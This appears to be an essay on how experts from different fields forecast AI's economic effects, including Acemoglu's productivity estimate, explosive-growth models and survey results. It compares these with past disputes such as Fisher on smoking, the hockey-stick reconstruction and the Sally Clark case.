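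Working backwards from the experts' answers to their beliefs is more worrying. If the experts had all reasoned like this forecaster, an average answer of 23% would mean that they saw only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. If they had expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, it would mean that they saw a 23% chance. Nobody can tell from the answers which is closer to what they believed.

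The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute used squared error, which rewards a forecaster for giving the average share she expects, here 36%. Under absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case. Few people are likely to have worked this out during a long survey. One of the panel's own forecasters had cited the 23% to Bouchard as a reason for her to change her mind about AI, but then realised he had misread the question and withdrew most of his claim.

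Bouchard couldn't persuade the institute, but titotal took up the argument and succeeded. By early December 2025 the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. This corrected the description, but readers still couldn't tell which question each expert had thought he was answering.

The institute asked the question this way because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score, whereas anyone can count votes. Karger also argued that the report had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, and that this error had little effect on them. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but thought this was the question most readers would care about. titotal suggested asking experts for their own probability and then, separately,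 how they expected the panel to vote. The first answer would show what they believe, and researchers could score the second.

Bouchard also raised an objection that is harder to check. The survey's slowest scenario still included a good deal of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher. She suspected that this made respondents expect more progress than they otherwise would have. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covered slower outcomes, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

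Wording can have large effects. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for full automation was 2047 when the question was about "tasks" and 2116 when it was about "occupations". But that doesn't show that the wording of the LEAP question had such an effect, and as Bouchard says, nobody can find out from the answers to a single version. The institute would have to give some respondents a scenario with almost no progress and compare the results.

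Bouchard also thought there was much less than a 0.1% chance that AI would reach everything in the slow scenario by the end of 2030. Another commenter thought most of the abilities it describes were close to what AI could already do in 2025. AI has since gone further in mathematics than the scenario describes, though the robots may take longer. Bouchard's forecast looks far too confident, but she was right about the votes.

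## Economists and AI researchers on growth and jobs

Two common warnings about AI are that it will put a large share of people out of work and that economic growth will become too fast for governments to manage. AI researchers and company leaders make many of these forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Moll and Imas report that he has also said it could raise economic growth to 10–15% a year.

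A forecaster who predicts either outcome from a capable system has to assume how quickly companies will adopt it, what displaced workers will do next and whether the rest of the economy can keep up. These are questions in economics, where most AI researchers are outsiders. Economists who forecast small effects also have to make assumptions outside their field, about how good AI will become and how soon.

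AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) lists forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won a Nobel prize in 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His method is a multiplication:

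Productivity gain = share of work affected × average cost saving on that work

For example, if AI cut the cost of 10% of the economy's work by 20%, productivity would rise by 2%. Acemoglu calculated the share of work affected and the average cost saving from four inputs.

| Input | Figure | Where it came from | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | 20% | Ratings of what language models such as GPT-4 could do | About AI |
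| Part of that work worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision | Partly about AI, partly economic |
| Saving on labour | 27% | The average of two experiments with early AI tools | About AI |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | Economic statistics | Economic |

Multiplying the first two figures gives 4.6% of all work, and multiplying the last two gives a saving of about 15%. The product of these two results is a gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then cut the ten-year figure to about 0.55%, because the experiments had used tasks that are easy to learn and he expected AI to save less on harder ones.

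Other economists have put different inputs into the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that did this. They estimate productivity gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimated that AI could automate at least half of the work in about 42% of jobs, and forecast a productivity gain of 1.5% by 2035.

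The formula tends to produce small estimates. If AI could affect twice as much work as Acemoglu assumed, twice the share of that work was worth automating, and the savings were twice as large, the estimated gain would be eight times his but still less than 6% over ten years. The formula is also an approximation that works best for small changes, so choosing it assumes that AI's effects will be limited. If AI took over most work, wages, prices and spending would all shift, and today's shares of the economy would be a poor guide.

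*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones, such as faster research. It argues that even a fairly mild change, in which more fields make discoveries using large amounts of computing power, could double productivity growth.

### How the guesses about AI have aged

Acemoglu's 20% reflects what people thought language models could do in 2023. Since then, AI systems have gone from writing short pieces of text and code to completing software tasks that take a person hours, so the figure is probably too low. The 23% also looks dated. Companies usually had to adapt a vision system to each job, which was worthwhile only for large jobs, but a single general model can now do many kinds of office work.

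There is less reason to raise the 27%. METR measured smaller time savings in its follow-up trial with programmers, although these were probably underestimates. Economists had also greatly overestimated how much AI would help before the first trial.

Acemoglu still expects a gain of about 0.55% over the decade (Lichtenberg, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, June 2026). Much of his argument is now about adoption. In a July 2026 essay, translated in 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he points out that speech-recognition software was already 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers got almost nothing from it for the next two decades because of company takeovers, badly chosen markets and software that didn't work together. He expects that within ten years AI will be able to fully take over less than 5% of work.

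He may be right about adoption, where an economist's judgement deserves weight. But the 0.55% came from inputs that described the AI of 2023, so readers shouldn't treat it as a calculation about the AI of 2026.

The employment data are inconclusive. Digital Today reported in May 2026 that Acemoglu saw no clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs in the studies so far. One US study found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

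### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, start from the assumption that AI becomes able to do most or all of the work people do. They call growth explosive if world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak in a single year. They think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even.

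Their main argument is about feedback. An economy can use its output to build more machines, but it can't build more workers. If AI could do people's jobs, it could build those too, and some of the new workers would do research that made all the others more productive. In a standard model of growth, the economy then keeps accelerating if:

β + r > 1

Here β measures how strongly output responds to more machines and AI workers, and r measures how strongly technology responds to more research. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32, based on a study of the US economy. At that value, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If β is 1, doubling the machines and AI workers doubles output, and the better technology adds another 25%, so twice the inputs produce 2.5 times the output, which the economy can reinvest. With r at 0.32, growth accelerates for any β above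 0.68.

Another of their arguments requires only cheap AI workers, not new ideas. If the economy invests a fifth of its output, growth passes 30% a year once the hardware to replace one worker costs less than about $15,000. They estimated that cost at $15,000, based on a guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If the true figure is ten times higher, so is the cost, and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices, though they expected those prices to keep falling. The growth model is ordinary economics, but the result depends on a guess about brains and computers that few economists could check.

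Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence, because they are applying growth models to conditions that nobody has tested them in.

### The slowest tasks limit output

Economists often reply that growth depends on the work AI can't do. If a hospital could diagnose patients instantly but had the same number of nurses, it could treat only a few more people. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. As some goods become cheap, the things that are still slow and expensive to produce make up more of the economy and hold back overall growth.

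Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for this. Let f be the share of tasks that AI can't do cheaply, and suppose that everything else becomes practically free. The people who used to do the automated tasks move to the ones that remain. Output then grows by a factor of:

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the economy can use more of one task to make up for less of another. When σ is zero, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions.

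| Share of tasks AI can't do | Output if tasks can't replace each other (σ = 0) | Output if they partly can (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 times today's | 1.6 times today's |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |

The difference between 50% and 10% matters far more than anything in Acemoglu's calculation, and Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they have no good information about which is closer to the truth. They also take their values for σ from studies of how easily machines replace workers, which may differ from how easily one task replaces another.

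Annual growth also depends on how quickly the change happens. Quadrupling output takes 15% growth a year over ten years, but less than 5% over 30. Moll and Imas think 4–5% is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, because they expect AI to affect growth only after long and unpredictable delays. They decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so they don't contradict Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for the whole century.

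*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, shows how much a single model's results can vary with its assumptions about AI. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030 and barely changes unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

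### What four groups forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked both economists and AI experts to estimate how fast AI would improve and how it would affect the economy, so each group answered the other's question as well as its own. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. They also made forecasts for a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

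On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, a moderate one 47% and a slow one 39%. The table shows each group's median forecasts, first overall and then assuming rapid progress. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and was about 62% at the time.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 (overall / rapid) | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 (overall / rapid) | Participation rate, 2050 (overall / rapid) |
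|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58.3% / 55% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60% / 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60% / 57.7% |

No group's median came close to 30% growth, even in the rapid scenario. The economists mostly cited slow adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

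The economists' forecasts for jobs were more dramatic than their forecasts for growth. A participation rate of 55% would be far below any rate since women entered the workforce in large numbers. Ageing would explain some of the fall, but the researchers attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI. When they combined the economists' ranges of uncertainty for the rapid scenario, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050.

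These results warrant caution. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, but few completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to past growth rates. Some respondents didn't fully accept the rapid scenario and assumed that robots would improve more slowly than it specified. If the bottleneck argument is right, slower progress in robotics could reduce growth substantially.

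### Whether they disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected published forecasts and concluded that people disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve. The survey's researchers reached the opposite conclusion, using a standard rule for splitting up variance, which is a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|S)] + Var(E[Y|S])

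Y is the outcome, such as growth, and S is the scenario for AI progress. The first term is the average spread of forecasts within each scenario. The second is the spread between the scenarios' average forecasts.

Suppose rapid progress has a 20% chance. If progress is slow, half the economists expect 1% growth and half expect 3%, so the average is 2% and the variance is 1. If progress is rapid, half expect 2% and half expect 6%, so the average is 4% and the variance is 4.

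- Within scenarios: (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 4) = 1.6
- Between scenarios: the overall average is 2.4%, so the variance is (0.8 × 0.4²) + (0.2 × 1.6²) = 0.64

The total is 2.24, and 71% of it is within scenarios, so most of the spread would remain even if everyone learned how fast AI would improve.

In the economists' actual forecasts of growth to 2030, 95% of the variance was within scenarios. Most of that was each economist's own uncertainty, so the researchers separated it from disagreement between economists. Disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario accounted for 16% of the total variance, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3%. For labor force participation in 2050, the figures were 40% and 0.2%.

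This is good evidence about the people surveyed, but it depends on the fact that few of them thought rapid AI progress would change growth very much. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, an economist at 20% should forecast only 0.13 points more than one at 6.7%. If it adds 27 points, as the highest forecasts imply, the difference is 3.6 points, and differing views on how fast AI will improve become a major source of disagreement about growth. Cunningham's collection included forecasts from people in the AI industry who expect very large effects, so both conclusions could be right for the forecasts they cover.

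The method also combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one. Economists disagreed about how likely slow progress was, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 17% to 60%, and the calculation counts some of that disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about economics.

A second panel gives some support to the researchers' conclusion. When LEAP asked similar questions in February 2026, its economists gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, compared with 10% in the first survey. Yet their median growth forecast for 2025–2029 under rapid progress was 3.0%, slightly lower than the first group's 3.3%. LEAP's computer scientists forecast 5%.

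### Whose view counts on each part

Machine-learning researchers deserve more weight on what AI will be able to do by 2030, especially those who have forecast recent progress well. Economists deserve more weight on how companies adopt a new technology and what happens to the workers it displaces. But economists disagree so much with one another that no single economist, even a Nobel laureate, can be taken to speak for the profession.

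Economists' expertise is also weakest in the most extreme cases, because no economy has ever had machines that could do nearly everything a worker does. The economists seem to recognise this, since they gave much wider ranges for the rapid scenario.

Economists go further outside their field when they make claims about AI itself. In October 2026 Acemoglu argued on social media that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence, and that people wrongly equate goal-driven behaviour with intelligence, since even plants and insects have goals. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects these posts with Gans's replies. Acemoglu's work on productivity doesn't make him an authority on what intelligence is. *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports a claim closer to his expertise, that widespread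 automation won't happen in the next few years, contrary to predictions by Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Even this claim about automation depends partly on how capable AI becomes.

### Hinton on radiologists

AI researchers also make claims outside their expertise. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He added that it might take ten.

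Even the longer deadline has now passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US training programmes were offering a record number of radiology posts, about 1,200, and that radiologists earned an average of around $520,000 a year, almost 50% more than in 2015. The *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

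His forecast had a technical premise and an economic one. The technical premise, that software would read scans better than people, was partly right. AI tools can match or beat radiologists at spotting particular problems, but they often do worse on scans from hospitals they weren't trained on. Acemoglu similarly says, in the essay that 虎嗅网 translated, that AI's impressive results in radiology come from laboratory conditions.

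The economic premise, that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once software could read scans, is the one that clearly failed. In a study of three Canadian hospitals, radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on other work, such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI took over all the interpretation, each radiologist could handle about 56% more cases, since 1 ÷ 0.64 is 1.56. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than that, and cheaper, faster scans give doctors a reason to order more. Rules on who may sign a report and questions about who is liable for a mistake also keep people involved.

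Hinton's mistake is a reason to discount his forecasts about jobs, but it is little reason to doubt his understanding of neural networks. It also doesn't show that AI won't replace workers in other professions. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because AI couldn't do the other 64% of their work. An economist who expects the same to happen in another profession still has to estimate how much of that profession's work AI can do.

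## What past disputes between fields show

Most disputes about AI risk can't be settled yet, but some older disputes in which statisticians, economists or forecasters criticised specialists in other subjects are largely over. Five well-documented ones concern smoking and lung cancer, the temperature record of the past thousand years, the future of polar bears, the deaths of two babies and the price of metals. For each, a reader can ask what the critics claimed, which part of it was right, whether the conclusion they criticised held up, and what settled the dispute.

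### Ronald Fisher on smoking and lung cancer

When Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began to study the rise in lung cancer, the main suspected causes were air pollution and tobacco. Doll and Hill (1950) wrote that there was very little direct evidence and that most of it concerned tobacco. They compared hospital patients who had lung cancer with patients who had other diseases. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other diseases.

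Ronald Fisher, who had invented much of modern statistics and was also a leading geneticist, became the best-known critic of the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. He didn't dispute that smokers got more lung cancer. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, he recalled that most statisticians had at first seen a good case for further investigation. He complained that researchers had then mostly repeated the same kind of survey while growing more confident in their reports.

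Fisher (1959), in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, offered two other explanations. The early stages of cancer might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke, or the same genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer.

Fisher looked for evidence of the genetic explanation in twins. Among 51 pairs of identical male twins in Germany, 24% had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with about half of 31 non-identical pairs. A writer in *New Scientist* objected that identical twins might just copy each other. Fisher then obtained British data, mostly on female twins, that answered the objection well. Of 27 identical pairs separated at birth or soon after, only four had different habits, compared with five of the 26 pairs who grew up together.

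Fisher also found an awkward result in Doll and Hill's own data. If smoke causes lung cancer, smokers who inhale should get lung cancer more often. But about 62% of the male smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 68% of those without it. Fisher calculated that inhaling appeared to cut lung cancer by more than 10%, and asked sarcastically why the researchers hadn't announced that they had found a way to prevent the disease.

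### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues worked out what Fisher's genetic explanation would require. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Suppose smoking is harmless and a gene is responsible for the whole difference. Let k be the number of times by which the gene multiplies the risk, p₁ the share of smokers who carry it and p₀ the share of non-smokers who do. The risk among smokers, divided by the risk among non-smokers, is then:

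Risk ratio = [1 + p₁(k − 1)] / [1 + p₀(k − 1)]

This ratio can't be larger than either k or p₁/p₀. To produce a ratio of nine, the gene would have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least nine and be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

In practice it would have to be even stronger. If the gene multiplied the risk by 20 and 5% of non-smokers carried it, 87% of smokers would have to carry it. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, the explanation would fail, because smokers' risk would be only 6.9 times that of non-smokers even if every smoker had the gene.

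Nobody knew of any such gene. Fisher's twin data showed that genes influence smoking, but not that they divide smokers from non-smokers so sharply, or that the same genes cause cancer. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, says the 1959 paper dealt Fisher's hypothesis a "deathblow".

Fisher was partly right about the genes. In 2008 geneticists linked a common variant both to heavier smoking and to lung cancer. But each copy of the variant raises the risk of lung cancer by only about 30%, far too little to explain a ninefold difference.

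Later evidence undermined Fisher's other arguments. He pointed out that over the previous 50 years smoking had increased more among women, while lung cancer had increased faster among men. But the disease takes decades to develop and most women had started smoking later than men, so their death rate rose steeply after he wrote. He also argued that smokers who inhaled had less lung cancer, but larger studies found that they had more.

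Several kinds of evidence together settled whether smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers followed healthy smokers and non-smokers for years to see who fell ill, found a lower risk among people who had quit, and produced tumours in animals with tobacco tar. In 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In *When Genius Errs*, Stolley (1991) judged that Fisher's analysis of the question was flawed, despite his great contributions to statistics.

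Hill and Cornfield, who disagreed with Fisher about smoking, were also statisticians. Hill was a past president of the Royal Statistical Society, and Cornfield had trained through practice rather than a degree. They used the same methods as Fisher but knew the evidence on smoking much better, so it would be a mistake to remember the dispute as a statistician failing to understand medicine.

The hidden-cause objection has also been right about other subjects. Several studies found less heart disease among women who took hormone replacement therapy, but randomised trials then found that the treatment increased it, though some researchers still dispute the effect. According to *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science*, a hidden cause only weakly linked to taking the hormones, with an odds ratio of 1.13, could have explained the apparent benefit. A critic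 who says that a hidden cause might explain a result should therefore say how strong it would have to be. Cornfield's calculation let readers compare that strength with what anyone had observed.

### McIntyre and McKitrick on the hockey stick

Thermometer records cover only about the last 150 years, so climate scientists estimate earlier temperatures from tree rings, ice cores, corals and other natural records. In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined many of these into an estimate for the northern hemisphere back to 1400, and a year later they extended it to 1000. Their graph fell slightly for centuries and then rose sharply in the 20th century, so it looked like a hockey stick. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, featured it in its 2001 report.

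The critics were Stephen McIntyre, who worked in mineral exploration, and Ross McKitrick, an economist. In *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance* (2005), they traced a fault to a step in the computer code that the original papers hadn't described.

Mann's group used principal component analysis, which condenses many series into a few main patterns and gives most weight to the series that vary most. Analysts normally measure each series from its average over the whole period. The group's code instead measured the North American tree-ring series from their average between 1902 and 1980.

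Suppose a series stays at 0 from 1400 to 1901 and at 1 from 1902 to 1980. Its squared deviations add up to about 68 when measured from its average over the whole period, but to 502 when measured from its 20th-century average. Using the 20th-century average therefore makes the series appear to vary seven times as much and gives it far more weight, while a series with no change in the 20th century gets no extra weight.

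McIntyre and McKitrick tested the method on random numbers. They generated 70 series with no underlying trend, in which each year resembled the years before, as in tree rings, and repeated this 10,000 times. The main pattern was shaped like a hockey stick more than 99% of the time, compared with 15.3% when they used the normal average. In the real data, 15 high-altitude pine sites out of 70 accounted for 93% of the variance in the main pattern. There was some doubt about whether growth in those pines reflected temperature at all.

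### What the critics got wrong

The geologist Peter Huybers repeated the analysis and found that the bias was real but smaller than the critics had made it look. In *Comment on "Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance"* (2005), he points out that the critics had corrected the average but hadn't adjusted for some trees varying much more than others. On the critics' own index of how much a pattern resembles a hockey stick, the original method scored 1.6, the critics' method scored 0.3, and the standard method, with both adjustments, scored 0.8. When Huybers simply averaged the tree rings, the choice of method made almost no difference.

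He also found an error in the critics' test of whether the reconstruction was better than chance. They had said it needed a score of 0.59 to pass, and its reported score was 0.51. But their simulated temperatures varied only about a quarter as much as they should have. Correcting this lowered the pass mark to about zero, as Mann's group had originally said. As in the dispute over AI 2027, the outsiders had found a real fault and had made mistakes of their own.

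### Two reports on the same graph

The US Congress received two assessments of Mann's climate reconstruction in 2006. The statisticians Wegman, Scott and Said wrote one of them, *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the ‘Hockey Stick’ Global Climate Reconstruction*, after a House committee asked Edward Wegman for advice. They called the criticisms of Mann's analysis "valid and compelling" and found that the analysis couldn't support the claim that the 1990s were the hottest decade of the millennium. They also found that researchers on past climates relied heavily on statistics but seemed to have little contact with statisticians.

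The other assessment came from 12 scientists appointed by the National Research Council, among them climate scientists, geologists and statisticians. Their chair, Gerald North, wrote in the preface to their report, *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006), that "few individuals have expertise in all aspects of the work". The committee agreed that researchers shouldn't use Mann's version of the method. But it found that the method had little effect on the hemisphere's estimated average temperature, since other groups had obtained similar curves without it.

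The National Research Council committee did reduce the certainty of the conclusion. It had high confidence that the last few decades of the 20th century were warmer than any comparable period in 400 years, but it called the same claim for 1,000 years only "plausible". It had even less confidence in statements about a single decade or year. The committee also found that researchers had underestimated the uncertainty in their reconstructions, and it reported newer work suggesting that past temperature swings might have been about twice as large as earlier estimates.

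The two reports seem to contradict each other mainly because they answered different questions. Wegman and colleagues asked whether a particular analysis supported its conclusion, which statisticians can judge from the data and the code. The National Research Council asked whether the conclusion was likely to be true, which also required people who could interpret glaciers, boreholes and ice cores. Someone who read only the Wegman report could easily have concluded that the past thousand years had been as warm as the 1990s, though the statisticians never said so.

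Two other climate researchers, Wahl and Ammann, redid Mann's temperature reconstruction with and without the disputed steps. In *Robustness of the Mann, Bradley, Hughes reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere surface temperatures* (2007), they found that early 15th-century temperatures should be about 0.05 to 0.10 degrees higher, and that the late 20th century still stood out as unusually warm. They kept the rest of Mann's method and he answered some of their questions, so this wasn't wholly independent confirmation.

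Later studies were more independent. *Consistent multidecadal variability in global temperature reconstructions and simulations* (PAGES 2k Consortium) used seven statistical methods and a worldwide set of records. *Progress and uncertainties in global and hemispheric temperature reconstructions* (Anchukaitis and Smerdon, 2022), a review of the field, concludes that the world was very probably warmer by the late 20th century than at any earlier point in the past thousand years. It also describes lasting uncertainty about earlier centuries and criticises the IPCC for returning to a single curve in its latest report. McIntyre and McKitrick's objections to the statistics were largely correct, but the conclusion no longer depended on those statistics.

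### Armstrong and Green on climate and polar bears

The closest parallel to superforecasters judging AI researchers is a pair of audits by the forecasting researchers J. Scott Armstrong and Kesten Green. Armstrong had compiled a checklist of 140 principles for good forecasting, drawn from studies in many fields. The principles include testing a method on past data, using several independent experts and comparing the result with a simple benchmark.

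In 2007 Armstrong and Green applied the checklist to the IPCC's chapter on climate models. They found enough information to rate 89 of the principles and judged that the climate scientists had violated 72 of them. A second audit dealt with polar bears. The US government was deciding whether to list the species as threatened, and the US Geological Survey had written nine reports to help it decide. INFORMS, the society that published the second audit, says the auditors began it at the request of the State of Alaska.

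In *Polar Bear Population Forecasts*, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2008) looked through the 444 works that the nine reports cited and found no evidence that anyone had validated the forecasting methods. They then rated the two reports that mattered most for the decision, and judged that one had properly applied 15% of the relevant principles and the other 10%. On average, the two reports clearly broke 46% of the principles and apparently broke another 23%. They concluded that the forecasts were unscientific and should not affect the decision.

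Some of the criticism was fair. One of the two forecasts relied on the judgement of a single polar bear expert, Steven Amstrup, who was also its lead author. The other used five years of data on one population to project many decades ahead. A forecaster can see that both are weak foundations for a precise number without knowing anything about bears.

Amstrup and six colleagues replied in 2009 with *Rebuttal of “Polar bear population forecasts”*, which argues that the criticisms were mistaken or rested on misconceptions, and that the principles were "too ambiguous and subjective" to use for an audit. The second objection is serious because two people can read the same report and disagree about whether its authors used "diverse" experts or an "appropriate" model. Here, the raters had also written the checklist. A better test would have had several people score the methods separately, without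 knowing the forecasts' conclusions.

A forecast with a low score can still contain information. Polar bears catch most of their food by hunting seals from sea ice, and the ice is shrinking. This is a reason to expect fewer bears, even if nobody can reliably say how many fewer. An official who throws out a badly made forecast still has to decide what to expect.

Armstrong and Green's preferred benchmark was a forecast that global temperature would not change. The IPCC projected in 2007 that the world would warm by about 0.2°C a decade over the next two decades, and it has warmed by at least roughly that much. The IPCC's procedure failed most of the checklist, but its projection was more accurate than the rule Armstrong and Green recommended. A no-change rule works well when nothing is pushing a quantity in one direction, but greenhouse gases were pushing temperatures up, and physicists had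 understood why for over a century.

Only the legal part of the polar bear dispute is settled. The government listed the species as threatened in May 2008, and the courts upheld the decision. The Geological Survey had forecast that about two-thirds of the world's polar bears would be gone by mid-century. Since then some populations have shrunk and others have held steady, so it's too early to judge the forecast.

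Most forecasts of AI catastrophe would do badly on the same checklist. They have no past cases to test their methods on, and many rely on one person's judgement. That would be a good reason to distrust a precise figure such as 12%, but it wouldn't show that the risk is close to zero. Assuming a near-zero risk is the equivalent of assuming that temperatures will stay the same.

### The Sally Clark case

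In the Sally Clark case, a specialist made a statistical mistake and outside statisticians corrected it. Clark, an English solicitor, had a son who died suddenly in December 1996, aged 11 weeks. Her second son died in January 1998, aged eight weeks. Prosecutors charged her with murdering both.

At her trial in 1999 the paediatrician Roy Meadow gave the jury a figure from a large study of infant deaths. For a family like Clark's, in which nobody smoked, someone had a job and the mother was over 26, the chance that a baby would die suddenly of natural but unexplained causes was 1 in 8,543. To get the chance of two such deaths, he squared it:

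1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000

He told the jury that this would happen by chance about once in a hundred years. The jury convicted Clark by ten votes to two.

Squaring the figure is correct only if the two deaths are independent, meaning that the first makes the second no more or less likely. Brothers share many of their genes and usually a home, so whatever killed the first may well threaten the second. If one such death makes another ten times as likely, the chance of both is 1 in 7.3 million, not 1 in 73 million. Meadow's figure also took account of facts that lowered the family's risk but ignored one that raised it, since boys are more likely than girls to die this way. (Anyone who multiplies the steps towards an AI catastrophe as if they were unrelated makes the same mistake about independence.)

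The other error was to treat the result as the chance that Clark was innocent. Even if 1 in 73 million had been correct, it would have been the chance that an innocent family would lose two babies in this way. The jury needed to know how likely it was that the deaths were natural, given that two babies had died. That also depends on how often mothers murder two of their babies, which is extremely rare too.

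The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that double natural deaths of this kind outnumber double infant murders by about nine to one. Before considering any other evidence, the chance that a pair of deaths was natural would then be:

9 / (9 + 1) = 90%

Hill's ratio is uncertain, because both events are rare and some deaths may have been misclassified. At half his ratio, 4.5 to one, the chance would still be 82%, and either figure is far from 1 in 73 million.

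Clark's first appeal failed in 2000, when the judges decided that the statistics had mattered little to the verdict. In October 2001 the Royal Statistical Society took the unusual step of publicly stating that the 1 in 73 million figure had no statistical basis, because Meadow had given no evidence of independence and there were strong reasons to doubt it. It also warned against reading the figure as the chance that Clark was innocent. The society didn't say whether Clark was innocent, since that depended on medical evidence its members weren't qualified to judge.

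Clark won her second appeal in January 2003, after more than three years in prison, mainly because a pathologist had failed to disclose laboratory tests that found bacteria in her younger son's body, which suggested that he might have died of an infection. The judges added that the misleading statistics alone would probably have been enough to overturn the conviction. The statisticians had been right on both points for more than a year by then, but Clark stayed in prison until new evidence offered another explanation for one of the deaths.

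Meadow knew a great deal about sick children, but when he multiplied two probabilities he was doing statistics, which was outside his field, and the jury had no easy way to notice.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s because population was growing faster than the food supply. He expected other resources to run short too. The economist Julian Simon disagreed, arguing that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises and people look for more of it, use less or find a substitute, so it eventually becomes cheaper than before.

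In 1980 Simon offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the parties drew up a contract for $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the five metals together cost more in 1990, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less. During the decade the world's population grew by more than 800 million, the largest increase in any decade up to then. All five metals became cheaper, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

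People still cite the bet as proof that Simon was right about resources. In 2010 the economist Katherine Kiel and two colleagues checked who would have won the same bet in other years. They found that Ehrlich would have won in more than 60% of the ten-year periods since 1900. Metal prices were high in 1980, which made it a good year for Simon to start.

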